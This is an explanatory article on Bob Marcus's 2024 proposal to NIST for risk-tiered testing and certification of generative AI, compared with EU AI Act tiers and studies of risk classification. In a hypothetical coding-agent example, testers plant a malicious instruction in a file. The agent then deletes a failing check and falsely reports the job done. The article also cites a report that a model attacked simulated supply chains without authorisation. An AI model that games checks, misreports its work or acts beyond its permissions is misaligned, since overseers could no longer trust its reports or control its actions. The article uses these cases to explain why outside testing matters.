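# Risk-tiered testing and certification of generative AI before delivery, with a government safety institute deciding the route

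## The proposal, its author and the terms it uses

In February 2024, Bob Marcus proposed that a new US government institute oversee the delivery of generative AI (systems that produce text, images, computer code and other content). He made the proposal in *Response to NIST's RFI*, a reply to a request for information (RFI) from the US standards agency NIST. Each product would receive a risk rating before its maker delivered it. A low-risk product could be delivered directly, without outside testing or a certificate. A high-risk product would first go to testers outside the company that made it, and could earn a certificate by passing their tests.

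Governments already sort many goods by risk. For example, a new medicine needs approval before it goes on sale, but a bookshelf doesn't. Marcus's version is unusually broad because it applies the sorting to every stage of making an AI product, from the training data to the finished application. He wanted a body that was then three months old to run it.

### A request for information and one reply

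On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe, secure and trustworthy development and use of AI. Biden used the order to assign the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) several tasks, including writing guidelines for testing AI systems before release. NIST is a part of the Commerce Department that develops measurement methods and technical standards and does not regulate companies. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

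On December 21, 2023, NIST (2023) published a request for information in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. Such a request invites anyone to send in evidence and ideas, but nobody has to reply and the replies do not bind the agency. NIST set a deadline of February 2, 2024 and a limit of 25 pages, and said it was especially interested in "specific and actionable" information. When it announced the request on December 19, NIST (2023) said the replies would inform draft guidance, which the public could then comment on.

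Several of the topics are close to what Marcus later proposed. NIST invited views on "checks and controls before applications are presented forward for public consumption", on the risks that arise when one developer refines another's model, and on how to define, trace and disclose incidents. It also asked whether small organisations could afford adversarial testing, and whether to test the model, the wider system or the particular deployment.

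NIST later posted a list of about 240 submissions. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI replied, as did a nurses' union, a group of twenty states and thirteen anonymous writers. Marcus's reply, like most, arrived on the day of the deadline.

Marcus wrote the proposal with the US AI Safety Institute in mind. A safety institute now usually means a government body that studies and tests AI systems. Vice President Kamala Harris announced the American one in November 2023, according to a timeline that NIST (2024) presented the following June. In workshop slides on the consortium of outside organisations that would support the institute, NIST listed four aims, which were to advance research, help produce consensus standards, create test environments and enable evaluations of AI's risks and effects. None of these amounts to approving a product or holding one back. In CSIS's *The U.S. Vision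 for AI Safety* (2024), a Washington think tank's transcript dated July 31, 2024, the host introduced Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, as head of an institution created "just in the past few months". Marcus was in effect suggesting a role for an organisation whose duties were still unsettled, and which a later administration would rename and redirect.

Marcus's comment runs to fourteen pages, but the proposal fills only the first. The rest is largely a collection of links, with quotations from other people's websites and papers and short remarks by Marcus in blue. For judging risk, he points to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's internal process for tracking catastrophic risks from its models. For testing, he draws on the AI Verify Foundation, a Singaporean open-source community that builds testing tools, and for problems found in use, on the AI Incident Database,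 a public catalogue of harms and near misses. In most of the blue remarks, he points out where an existing resource falls short or needs an owner. For example, OpenAI had recruited a network of outside experts to probe its models, and Marcus notes beside this that the world needs a network independent of any vendor.

In his comment, Marcus assigned the rating to "a risk evaluation team" without placing that team in any organisation. He expected the institute to have a part in "initiating, monitoring, and managing" the external tests and the incident database. In the fuller form of the scheme, the safety institute itself judges the risk and so determines which route a product takes.

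The later history of the text is only partly documented. According to a NIST list of comments, Bob Marcus sent a second submission, received on June 2, 2024, on a draft plan for American engagement in international AI standards. NIST revised that plan in July 2024 on the basis of 57 comments, according to *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (Dunietz, Latonero and Roberts, 2025). His was presumably among them. Marcus also reworked the delivery process as sets of slides, which he published himself after the February comment, though their exact dates are uncertain.

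There is little information about the man who wrote to NIST in 2024. He may be the Dr. Robert Marcus listed in *NBD-PWG Co-Chairs*, NIST's page of biographies for its working group on big data. The page describes him as chief technology officer of ET-Strategies, with many years in software standards and earlier jobs at Boeing, Hewlett-Packard and General Motors. The matching name and the shared interest in standards make this a reasonable guess, but they don't confirm it.

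### Who hands what to whom

Marcus uses *deliverable* for anything one party hands to another, including data sources, foundation models, fine-tuned packages, deployed applications and even an application's output. A foundation model, or base model, is a large model trained on broad data so that people can adapt it to many purposes. Fine-tuning adapts it to one of those purposes through further training on a narrower set of examples. The *producer* makes a deliverable and hands it over to the *consumer*, which can be a bank or a software company as well as a private person.

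The same company can be a consumer in one transaction and a producer in another. Suppose a laboratory trains a base model and licenses it to a health software firm. The firm fine-tunes the model on clinical correspondence and sells the result to a developer, who builds it into an application for drafting letters to patients. A clinic buys the application, and a doctor uses it. The software firm is a consumer when it licenses the base model and becomes a producer when it sells the fine-tuned version. It is then responsible for the effects of its own training, which the laboratory never saw. The developer also goes from consumer to producer when it sells the application.

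That chain contains three handovers before the doctor types anything, and each would call for a risk rating. Marcus also counted output as a deliverable, so the letter to the patient would be a fourth. No institute could rate every letter, so the process is workable only if an output takes the rating of the application that produced it, or if ordinary outputs count as low-risk by default. Marcus did not specify which rule would apply.

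The number of producers can also grow very quickly. In his comment, Marcus wrote that custom GPTs in particular needed a framework for risk evaluation and testing. These are versions of ChatGPT that users tailor to a purpose by writing instructions and choosing features, without programming, and then share with others. By his definitions, anyone who publishes one is a producer, so the same scheme covers hobbyists and the largest laboratories.

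A *risk rating* is the judgement that places a deliverable in a *risk tier*, a class of deliverables that must meet the same requirements before delivery. In *direct delivery*, the producer and consumer agree the handover between themselves, without external testing or a certificate. In *certified delivery*, the deliverable is handed over after it has passed external testing.

People often use the terms assurance, certification and accreditation loosely, but the differences affect who vouches for what. *Assurance*, the broadest term, means evidence that a system meets stated requirements, whether from a test, an audit of the producer's records or a certificate. *Certification* is a formal statement, by somebody entitled to make it, that a particular deliverable has met a particular set of requirements. It covers only those requirements, so a certificate for resistance to one kind of attack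 is no evidence about the accuracy of medical advice. *Accreditation* is formal recognition that a testing organisation is competent and independent enough for its results to count. In car inspection, certification corresponds to the car passing and accreditation to the garage's authorisation to inspect. Without accreditation, consumers have little way to know whether the organisation behind a certificate is competent and independent.

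*Red-team testing* takes its name from military exercises in which a red team plays the enemy. In AI, it means deliberately searching for failures by trying to draw out dangerous instructions, private data, false statements or other output the system should not produce. Unlike a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, it lets testers follow up what they find and adapt their approach. It is *external* when the testers do not work for the producer. Marcus used the phrase more broadly than most specialists would. He included standard benchmarks, and he suggested that the external team might write the prompts, judge the responses, issue the certificate, report problems and propose fixes. The same team would then find faults, advise on repairs and decide whether the repaired product passes, though a stricter scheme might separate these roles.

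An *incident* is a problem that somebody finds in a deliverable. Marcus used the word for faults that testers discover before release as well as for harm that has already happened to someone, so both kinds go into one database and back to the producer for repair. In everyday usage, the word usually means only harm that has already happened.

### Why the existing framework was not enough for him

When Marcus wrote, the main American guidance on AI risk was NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, released in January 2023. NIST describes it as a "voluntary resource" for organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI systems. It groups the work under four functions: *govern* (setting policies and assigning responsibility inside the organisation), *map* (working out the setting in which a system will operate and what could go wrong there), *measure* (assessing those risks, by testing among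 other means) and *manage* (deciding which risks to treat first and then treating them). An organisation applies the framework to itself and can choose whether to bring in outside reviewers.

Marcus wanted the institute to encourage producers to follow the framework, but wrote that this "will not be sufficient", because many generative AI deliverables are complex and people use them in such varied ways. He was concerned about the consumer. A company that buys a fine-tuned model cannot see how carefully the seller mapped and measured its risks, and has to rely on the word of a seller who wants the sale. External testing would give the buyer evidence from someone other than the seller, and a shared record of incidents would show whether known problems were being fixed.

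In the slides he went further, arguing that most of the benefit and most of the risk of generative AI lie in the applications people build on foundation models, while regulators focus on the models themselves. His complaint about regulators' focus had some merit. When NIST described its red-teaming assignment, it referred to developers of AI, "especially of dual-use foundation models", the order's term for powerful general-purpose models that could pose serious risks to security or public health.

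The argument for assessing downstream products is that the harm an error causes depends on how the model is used. The same base model can run a recipe assistant and a tool that helps a nurse decide which patient to see first. An invented fact that spoils a dinner when it comes from the recipe assistant could lead to a death when it comes from the nurse's tool. Whoever tests the base model cannot foresee every use later developers will find for it, and those developers can change its behaviour by fine-tuning it or connecting it to other software.

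Some dangers do not depend on the application, though. A base model that can give real help to somebody making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network, two of the risks on which NIST sought comment, has that ability before anyone builds a product around it. A fault in a base model can also spread to everything made from it, so one test of the model may replace hundreds of tests on applications. Few companies train large foundation models and a great many build applications, so a small agency can also keep track of the model developers far more easily.

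Marcus proposed treating everything in the chain as a deliverable and using the rating to allocate testing effort. This avoids a choice between testing the model and testing the application, and the design seems sound on that point. But it does not establish that most of the risk is downstream, and he gave no count of incidents by stage or estimate of harm. The proportion could well vary with the kind of harm, with biased hiring decisions arising at the application end and weapons knowledge closer to the base model.

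### The standing of the text

Marcus made the proposal as a private individual, first in a comment and then in slides he published himself. The comment's presence on a government website does not imply approval, because NIST had announced in advance that all comments would become part of the public record. There is no sign that NIST or the institute adopted the process.

The proposal is also a sketch. Marcus named no statute that would let an institute stop a producer from delivering an untested product, and NIST, which was assigned to write guidelines, had no such power to give it. He did not set thresholds between the tiers or estimate how many deliverables would fall into each. NIST had asked for information about costs and ease of implementation across all its topics, but he addressed neither in his comment. The tools he cited in support include research papers and working databases,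 but also a vendor's data sheet and several blog posts, and none of them is a trial of the whole process. Evidence on how such a process would perform therefore has to come from laws, government programmes and certification systems that already contain some of its parts.

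## The delivery process step by step

Marcus described the process more than once, and his versions do not fully agree. The fullest is a passage he called an "earlier posting" and reprinted at the end of a set of slides titled *US AI Safety Institute and Trustworthy AI Details*. It has these steps:

1. The producer tests its own deliverable and releases it.
2. The safety institute rates the deliverable's risk.
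3. If the rating is low, the producer and the consumer can agree on direct delivery.
4. If the rating is high, external testers examine the deliverable before the consumer receives it.
5. The testers send any problems they find to the producer. Once the producer has fixed all of them, testing resumes.
6. When the deliverable passes, it earns a certificate and the producer hands it over. This is certified delivery.
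7. A producer that does not have to undergo external testing can still ask for it, in order to gain a certificate. The deliverable then goes through steps 4 to 6 as well.

Step 1 looks out of order because the producer releases the deliverable before anyone outside has rated it. Marcus presumably meant release for rating, since if the public already had the product, a high rating could not keep it from them.

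A high-risk deliverable needs a certificate before delivery. The certificate is optional for a low-risk one, but a producer might want it as a selling point because some hospitals or banks refuse to buy uncertified software.

The repair loop in step 5 is very strict if Marcus meant it literally. A programmer can correct a wrong tax rate in an ordinary program, but a language model's tendency to invent facts is harder to remove. In his comment to NIST, Marcus quoted an article on fixing these inventions, known as hallucinations, by limiting the model's "creativity" setting, wording prompts more carefully and checking answers against outside sources. These measures can reduce the number of false answers but can't be relied on to eliminate them. Testers who kept looking would keep finding some, and the deliverable would never leave step 5. Marcus also wrote in the comment that fixes should go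 into the incident database "when available", so he may have expected some problems to remain unfixed. A workable rule would need a threshold, such as no failures that could injure someone and no more than a stated rate of minor ones.

### Differences between the versions

In his comment to NIST, Marcus left the rating to a "risk evaluation team" instead of the institute, and that team could work for the producer. One of his examples under risk analysis was OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assesses its own company's models. If teams like that did the rating, producers would in effect decide whether to face external testing.

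California's state government uses a compromise between self-rating and central review. Under the California Department of Technology's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Risk Assessment* (2025), state bodies rate their own generative AI systems in the first part of a form and complete the second part only if the rating is moderate or high. They must submit a case to the department at every risk level, and the department reserves the right to audit low ratings. State bodies have less reason than sellers to understate a system's risk, but a low rating saves them paperwork, so there is still a reason to audit them.

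The versions also differ on whether only high-risk deliverables need external testing or medium-risk ones need it too. If, for example, 50 of a month's 1,000 deliverables were high-risk and 300 were medium-risk, testing only the high-risk ones would mean 50 tests that month. Testing both groups would mean 350 and require a correspondingly larger testing workforce.

In the written part of the comment, Marcus said that high-risk deliverables "should be subjected to" external testing and that those which pass "can be certified", but he did not say that a producer must hold a deliverable back until it passes. Under that wording, a company could start selling a product while testers were still evaluating it. The earlier posting is firmer because it puts testing before delivery.

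The comment is also unclear about whether the least risky deliverables need external testing. Marcus wrote that low-risk applications "can bypass" it, yet his testing plan has a section headed "Lower Risk" with its own methods. He may have meant the mildest of the deliverables that need testing, with a truly low-risk group below them that skips it. Or he may have meant the tests for producers who volunteer, as in step 7. The voluntary reading fits the earlier posting better, but his remark that the extent of testing should depend on the risk could support either. Whether the maker of an ordinary office chatbot would have to go through external testing depends on which reading is right.

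### The two high-risk groups

In his comment, Marcus proposed different testing for two groups of high-risk deliverables. He used "higher risk" for systems that give advice in specialised fields such as medicine, finance and law, and "highest risk" for systems that change a physical or software environment, for example by operating a machine or editing files.

For specialised advice, Marcus proposed testing by a language model fine-tuned for the purpose, working with human experts in the field. He did not explain how they would divide the work. The model could write many realistic questions and sort the answers, while the experts write the hardest cases and judge the doubtful answers. The experts are there because a wrong drug dose can read as smoothly as a right one, and a tester without medical training would probably miss it. For generic applications, he proposed ordinary language models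 and human testers using evals, a form of benchmark. He cited research in which language models wrote the test questions, with much less human effort.

For systems that change their environment, he proposed testing in a simulation or a sandbox, which usually means a closed-off copy of the real setting where mistakes do no damage. Reading such a system's answers is not enough, because the harm comes from what it does. His example, Singapore's Generative AI Evaluation Sandbox, does not really fit. That programme brings companies together to try out evaluation methods and build a shared catalogue of tests, and it is not obviously a place to run a risky system safely.

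Marcus also defined the environment group very broadly, to include changes that are "direct or indirect (e.g. code generation, persuasion)". Almost any general-purpose chatbot can write code or argue a case, so on a literal reading most of them belong in the highest-risk group, although he listed generic applications as lower risk. He also placed large action models, which can control devices and take physical actions, under specialised advice, although by his own description they belong with the systems that change their environment. A narrower rule could limit the environment group to systems that act without a person approving each step, which would leave out a chatbot whose user reads the code before running it.

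### Three invented deliverables

Suppose that three companies license the same foundation model and each build a different product on it.

The first is a recipe chatbot, which a small company makes by giving a model a collection of recipes and telling it to stick to cooking. The company offers it to a supermarket chain and tests it, and the institute rates it low-risk. Once the company and the chain agree terms, the chain receives the chatbot by direct delivery and puts it in its shopping app. Offering it to shoppers is another handover, so on a strict reading the chain needs a rating too, though the institute could sensibly reuse the existing one if nothing has changed.

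Suppose the chain will buy the chatbot only if it has a certificate. The company requests external testing, and a tester asks the chatbot to suggest a dinner for a child with a peanut allergy. It suggests chicken with satay sauce, which is made from peanuts. The company has to fix this to get the certificate. But if the fix is too expensive, nothing in the seven steps prevents the company from withdrawing its request and looking for a less demanding customer, because the chatbot's low rating still permits direct delivery. A careful institute would rate the chatbot again because of the failed test, since a product that answers questions about allergies is close to giving medical advice.

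The triage assistant takes the other route from the start. It reads what patients write about their symptoms and suggests the order in which a clinic's nurse should see them. The institute rates it high-risk because it gives medical advice. A testing model writes several thousand patient messages, and doctors and nurses judge the order the assistant suggests. They find that it puts a man with a heart attack near the end of the queue because he describes the pain as indigestion. The producer receives the report, retrains the assistant on similar cases and sends it back.

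Testing then resumes, which could mean continuing from where it stopped or starting again. Retraining can spoil answers that were right before, so testers who check only the indigestion cases might miss new mistakes elsewhere. Starting again is safer, but it keeps the clinic waiting longer.

The assistant eventually passes, and the clinic receives it with a certificate. A few months later, the clinic's technician connects it to the appointment system so it can reorder the queue without the nurse. Because the assistant now changes a software environment, it needs simulation tests, which nobody has run. But the clinic has not handed the assistant to anyone else, so nothing triggers a new rating. This is a weakness in a process built around handovers, because consumers often adapt software for their own use.

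The third product is a coding agent, an AI system that carries out programming tasks by itself. It has write access, meaning it can change the files in a company's software project. The institute rates it high risk because it changes a software environment. The testers copy a realistic project onto machines with no outside connection, add fake passwords and customer records, and give the agent ordinary jobs. They also hide a malicious instruction in one of the files to see whether the agent follows it.

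The agent ignores the malicious instruction, but when it fails to repair a fault in the program, it deletes the automatic check that reveals the fault and reports that the job is done. A tester who read only the report would pass the agent. Simulations have exposed worse behaviour in real systems. In September 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked simulated software supply chains without authorisation more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

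Once the producer has fixed the agent and the testers have passed it, somebody has to decide what the certificate covers. The testers examined one version of the agent with one set of permissions. A customer might let it install software on live servers, which the testers never tried, or the producer might replace the underlying model the following month. A useful certificate would therefore have to name the version, permissions and setting the testers used.

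### What Marcus left unspecified

Marcus left out several things that a producer or consumer would need to know. Other schemes suggest possible answers to some of them.

- The process has no stated legal force, so it is unclear whether a producer could simply skip the tests. In June 2026, the US government chose a voluntary approach for a much narrower set of systems. Under Executive Order 14409, developers can ask whether a model counts as a covered frontier model, meaning that its cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold, and can then give the government early access to it. According to WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's summary, the order includes no mandatory safety testing and no government veto over a launch. In Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, lawyers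 at another firm quote a clause that rules out reading the order as authority for "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting".

- There are no time limits for the rating or the tests. The 2026 order caps early access at 30 days, and a developer can launch afterwards whatever officials have found. In Marcus's process, a high-risk deliverable has to pass first, so a slow institute could keep it off the market without ever deciding against it.

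- Marcus set no fees and did not settle who would pay for the tests. A charge that a large laboratory would barely notice could stop a hobbyist from publishing a custom GPT.

- Producers have no stated way to appeal against a high rating or a failed test, and consumers have no way to challenge a low rating. The EU's AI Act has an appeal procedure for decisions by notified bodies, the outside organisations that assess some high-risk systems, according to the European Commission's *Article 44*.

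- Marcus did not specify how long a certificate lasts or whether an update cancels it. Under the same article of the EU law, a certificate lasts at most five years for AI covered by EU product safety laws, such as those on machinery, and four years for a list of sensitive uses that includes hiring. Any extension depends on a new assessment. A system can also change a great deal before its certificate runs out, and AESIA's *Conformity assessment guideline*, from Spain's AI supervisory agency, has a separate section on assessment after a "substantial modification". Marcus's process would need a similar rule, and a way to tell a substantial change from a trivial one. Otherwise a producer would either have to repeat the full tests for every small update or could keep its certificate after replacing the whole model.

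- Open-weight releases do not fit the process well. In such a release, the producer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, for anyone to download. There may be no particular consumer with whom to agree on direct delivery. If a tester or user later finds a serious problem, the producer can publish a repaired version but cannot make people replace the copies they already have. Anyone can also fine-tune a copy and pass it on, which makes that person a producer, possibly one the institute has never heard of.

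- It is unclear who should rate a component whose later use is unknown. The recipe chatbot, the triage assistant and the coding agent all contain the same foundation model, but only the chatbot is low-risk. If the institute rated the model by its most dangerous likely use, almost every capable model would need external testing. If it waited for the applications, nobody would check the model beforehand for dangers that are already there, such as an ability to help with weapons. The institute could test the model for those dangers alone and leave the rest to later ratings, but the raters of each application would then need to know what the earlier tests had covered. Datasets are harder still, because the same collection of doctors' letters could train a spelling checker or a tool that diagnoses cancer.

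## How a deliverable gets its risk rating, and how often ratings are wrong

Everything in Marcus's process depends on the rating, yet he gave examples of high-risk deliverables instead of a rule for recognising them. His examples mix three methods. He rated medical and legal advice high-risk because of its intended use, and code-writing systems because they can change their surroundings. He also pointed to an OpenAI framework that sorts models by measured capability. Governments have added a fourth method, which measures the computation used in training. The four methods can give the same product different ratings because they rely on different facts, which become available at different times.

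### Four ways to rate a deliverable

To rate a product by intended use, the institute needs to know what it is for, who will use it and whom its answers will affect. The producer can usually supply this before it has finished building, so the rating can come early and with little work. But the rating then depends on the producer's own description. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants could call it a document organiser, and the maker of a general chatbot can truthfully say it has no particular use in mind. Raters can compare the description with the advertising. According to *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, a guide to draft EU guidelines by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, a disclaimer that excludes high-risk uses does not help a producer whose marketing invites them.

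Rating a system by its power to act requires different facts: which tools it can use, what permissions it has and whether a person approves each step. A model that drafts a reply to a supplier is fairly harmless, but the same model with access to the company's bank account could pay a fraudulent invoice. The customer often decides these things during installation, long after the producer has handed the product over. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from the World Internet Conference, an international body based in Beijing, defines frontier AI by its capabilities but adds that the boundary of the frontier shifts with tools, permissions and operating environments. A producer could get a lower rating by selling the model without connections and letting customers add them, or by including an approval button that most users will click without reading.

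A rating based on measured capability is harder to distort with a misleading description, because testers find out what the model can do. However, they need a finished or nearly finished model, so the rating comes late. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from an Oxford workshop of specialists, notes that capability tests are relatively simple to run but give only a lower bound, since a model may be able to do things its testers failed to draw out. Capabilities are also "jagged", so a poor score on one task may not predict a poor score on a closely related one. A producer that wanted a low rating could submit a weakened version, limit the testers' time and tools, or train the model to do badly on familiar test questions.

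Caputo and colleagues would prefer, where possible, to rate a model by its expected harm rather than by its capability alone. For example, a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5% chance unacceptable. Estimating those chances requires knowing who might misuse the model and how well potential victims can defend themselves. AI companies have only part of that information, and the memo recommends that government safety institutes supply some of the rest. For harms that are hard to quantify, such as damage to fundamental rights, it suggests tiers based on written scenarios. The US government uses a classified capability threshold for covered frontier models.

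Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs while training a model. For a language model, a common estimate is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where the parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model and the tokens are the words and word fragments it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Under the EU's AI Act, more than 10²⁵ operations creates a presumption that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, so this one falls short. Doubling the training text would take it over the line. In the United States, Biden's revoked Executive Order 14110 set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and California later used the same number in its law on frontier developers, SB 53.

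Compute is useful for rating risk early because a producer has to buy or rent the machines, so it knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts. EU law makes use of this by requiring the producer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. But compute is only a rough guide to danger. A producer can stop training just short of the threshold, train a small model on a larger one's answers, or let the model do more computation each time it answers a question. Better training methods also produce more capable models with the same compute, so a fixed threshold goes out of date. Compute is nearly useless for rating applications, since the recipe chatbot and the triage assistant from the earlier example share one foundation model and therefore almost all of their training compute.

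Marcus's chain of deliverables probably needs all four. An institute could use compute to identify which foundation models to test and capability tests to rate them, and would rate the applications built on top by their use and permissions. It would still face the problem that producers describe their own products.

### The European Union's tiers

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, is the main working example of rating by intended use. These are its tiers, with the dates now in force.

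| Tier | Example | Main consequence | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Social scoring | Nobody may sell or use it | February 2, 2025 |
| High-risk: listed uses | Software that ranks job applicants | Detailed requirements and an assessment before sale | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk: products under safety law | An AI safety component in a lift | The same, as part of the product's own assessment | August 2, 2028 |
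| Transparency | A customer-service chatbot | Users must know they are dealing with AI | August 2, 2026 |
| Low | A tool that sorts photographs of machine parts | No duties specific to the tier | – |

The two high-risk dates come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a set of amendments in force since July 27, 2026. The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for products, but lawmakers postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were running late. As of December 2026, no company has had to obey the high-risk rules, so evidence about the tiers comes from exercises rather than enforcement.

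The same amendments added two prohibitions, which took effect on December 2, 2026. They cover AI systems that produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and those that produce child sexual abuse material. A product is banned if its maker intends it for such images, or if they are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the product lacks reasonable safeguards. The second condition is close to a capability test, which seems sensible because sellers have a strong incentive to describe a "nudification" app as a photo editor.

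Marcus's tiers would give quite different results from the EU's. The coding agent with write access would probably fall outside the EU's high-risk tier, because the EU's list of uses does not include ordinary programming, but Marcus placed systems of that kind in his highest group. The recipe chatbot would have only transparency duties under the EU rules. The triage assistant would probably be high-risk in both schemes.

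### Exemptions that producers apply to themselves

The European Commission's *Article 6* sets out two ways a product can be classed as high-risk in the EU. The first covers AI that is itself a product under certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, if those laws require an outside assessment. The second covers the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, including hiring, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure.

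A producer on the second route can decide that its own system is exempt. The system must pose no significant risk of harm, and it must meet one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as turning free text into a table.
- It improves the result of work a person has already finished.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
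- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

None of these is available to a system that profiles people, for example by using personal data to predict how well they will perform at work. This probably rules out most software that ranks job applicants, but a tool that only converts their CVs to a common format could still qualify.

The producer has to write down its reasoning before the product goes on sale and register the system in an EU database. A national authority can ask for the written assessment, but the producer doesn't need its approval. The 2026 amendments removed two items from the database entry, including a brief summary of the producer's grounds for claiming the exemption. Outsiders can still see that a producer has claimed an exemption, but the producer now keeps its reasons on file unless an authority asks for them. Marcus's first version has the same weakness, because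 its risk evaluation team could work for the producer.

The Commission had until February 2, 2026 to publish guidelines on which AI systems are high risk. It published a draft in May and took comments until June 23, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High Risk* (2026). The draft would make the exemptions harder to claim. Lawyers at Cuatrecasas reported that the conditions must be read narrowly, and that a system cannot be exempt if it is part of a larger one whose joint output materially influences a decision about a person. Lawyers at Freshfields described a limited exception for components that are genuinely separable and do strictly procedural or preparatory work. On this reading, a producer could not split a hiring system into a CV reader, a scorer and a letter writer and exempt each as a small task.

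Lawmakers also narrowed the other route in 2026. It had long been unclear whether predictive maintenance software, which forecasts when a machine will fail, counts as a safety component. Under the new wording, software used solely for convenience, efficiency, quality control or similar purposes unrelated to safety does not count unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Clear cases are now easier to classify, but a producer still has to judge what would happen if its software failed.

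### When a high rating leads to an outside check

In Marcus's process, a high rating sends a deliverable to external testers. In the EU, the Act requires a conformity assessment for a product with a high rating, to check that it meets the legal requirements. The producer can usually carry out this assessment itself instead of using an outside assessor, called a notified body.

The European Commission's *Article 43* divides the listed uses between these routes. For hiring, education, law enforcement and nearly everything else on the list, the producer uses internal control and no notified body takes part. The exception is biometrics, such as software that recognises faces in a crowd. A biometrics producer can choose internal control only if it has fully applied harmonised standards, which are officially recognised as ways to meet the law, or equivalent specifications from the Commission. If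 neither exists when the rules start, the producer has to use a notified body. The four-year limit on certificates for listed uses therefore matters mainly for biometrics at present, because a producer that checks itself does not receive a certificate.

AI in products such as lifts and medical devices follows the procedure in the relevant product law. Some of those laws normally require a notified body but let a manufacturer assess its own product if it has applied harmonised standards. The 2026 amendments confirm that a manufacturer keeps this option when it adds high-risk AI, if it has also applied standards or specifications covering all the AI requirements. A system that falls under both a product law and the list, as a medical triage assistant might, follows the product law.

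The EU tier thus determines what a producer must do, but much less often determines who checks that it was done. A company could legally sell hiring software across the EU without any outside testing. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other listed uses after considering how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have the capacity. Marcus's proposal would in effect require outside assessment for those uses from the start.

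### What studies of ratings have found

The first sizeable classification exercise used drafts of the Act. In *AI Act* (2023), the German initiative appliedAI, which promotes the use of AI, classified 106 business systems. It rated 19 high-risk and 44 low-risk, suspected that one was prohibited and could not place the other 42. The high-risk share was therefore between 18% and 58%, depending on how many of the unclear cases were high-risk.

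The uncertainty varied by business function. Nine of the ten personnel systems were clearly high-risk and 13 of the 14 marketing systems clearly low-risk, but seven of the ten in accounting and finance were unclear. Some of the uncertainty came from ambiguity in ordinary words. For example, the draft covered systems that allocate tasks to workers, and the raters could not tell whether recommending a task counted as allocating it. They were also unsure whether a bank that looks for money laundering because the law requires it is acting on behalf of the police. These results are now mostly of historical interest, because the final Act has different criteria and the exemptions described above. The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database*, which holds the 2023 ratings, carries a warning to that effect.

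In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) studied how people apply the final text. They built an online questionnaire that leads to a risk tier and gave it to 78 employees of a company with more than 100,000 staff. Eleven used it under observation and the other 67 used it alone. Twenty-one of those 67 said they had difficulty with particular questions, and nine of the 21 named the question about whether another EU law requires an outside assessment of their product. Answering that question properly can require detailed knowledge of about 20 laws. People also struggled when their system had many functions or was still in development.

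Some of the observed mistakes would have raised a rating. Several people who reached the question about prohibited uses thought of ways somebody might misuse their system, but the question was about its intended use. Schnitzer and colleagues measured difficulty and confidence but did not compare the resulting tiers with correct answers. A person who found every question easy could still have reached the wrong tier.

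The largest classification exercise is *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, a 2026 study by the appliedAI Institute for Europe that covered 628 German startups and their 2,451 AI products or uses. Five language models classified each use by majority vote, and two experienced reviewers checked the labels. The study gave each startup the tier of its riskiest use. Of the 559 startups the reviewers could place, 142 (25.4%) were high-risk, 147 had transparency duties and 270 were low-risk.

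The automated rating matched the reviewers' final rating for 501 of the 559 startups, or 89.6%. Nearly all of the errors rated the risk too high. The models labelled 197 startups high-risk, including all 142 that the reviewers considered high-risk.

These figures are encouraging, but they probably overstate the models' accuracy. The reviewers saw the models' label before deciding, so they may have accepted some answers they would not have reached alone. The study also left out the 69 startups that nobody could place, which were presumably among the hardest. Counting them as failures lowers the success rate to 80%. The reviewers also did not consider the exemptions in Article 6, so some of the 142 might be able to leave the high-risk tier legally. The models dated from 2024 and early 2025. Current ones would probably make fewer reasoning mistakes, but they could not supply missing facts. For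 example, one startup sold software that analyses batteries. Its tier depended on whether customers used the software for a safety function, and its website had no information on this.

The institute concluded that the Commission had underestimated the high-risk share, because an official assessment in 2021 had predicted 5% to 15% of applications. But the institute's figure was a share of startups, not applications. The startups had about four uses each, and one high-risk use was enough to put the whole company in that tier. If each use independently had a 7% chance of being high-risk, about 25% of companies with four uses would have at least one high-risk use (1 − 0.93⁴). Uses within a company tend to resemble each other, so the true relationship is less simple, but a quarter of startups is compatible with the Commission's range for applications.

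None of these exercises measured how often two raters who work separately put the same product in the same tier. A good test would give identical files to several raters, keep their answers apart and correct for agreement by luck. The correction is important when most products are low-risk. Two raters who each label 5% of products high-risk at random will agree 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the time. A standard measure, Cohen's kappa, is

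κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If those two raters agreed on 95% of products, kappa would be only (0.95 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. An institute that reported 95% agreement might therefore have rather inconsistent raters.

### How a good rater can send mostly the wrong products to testing

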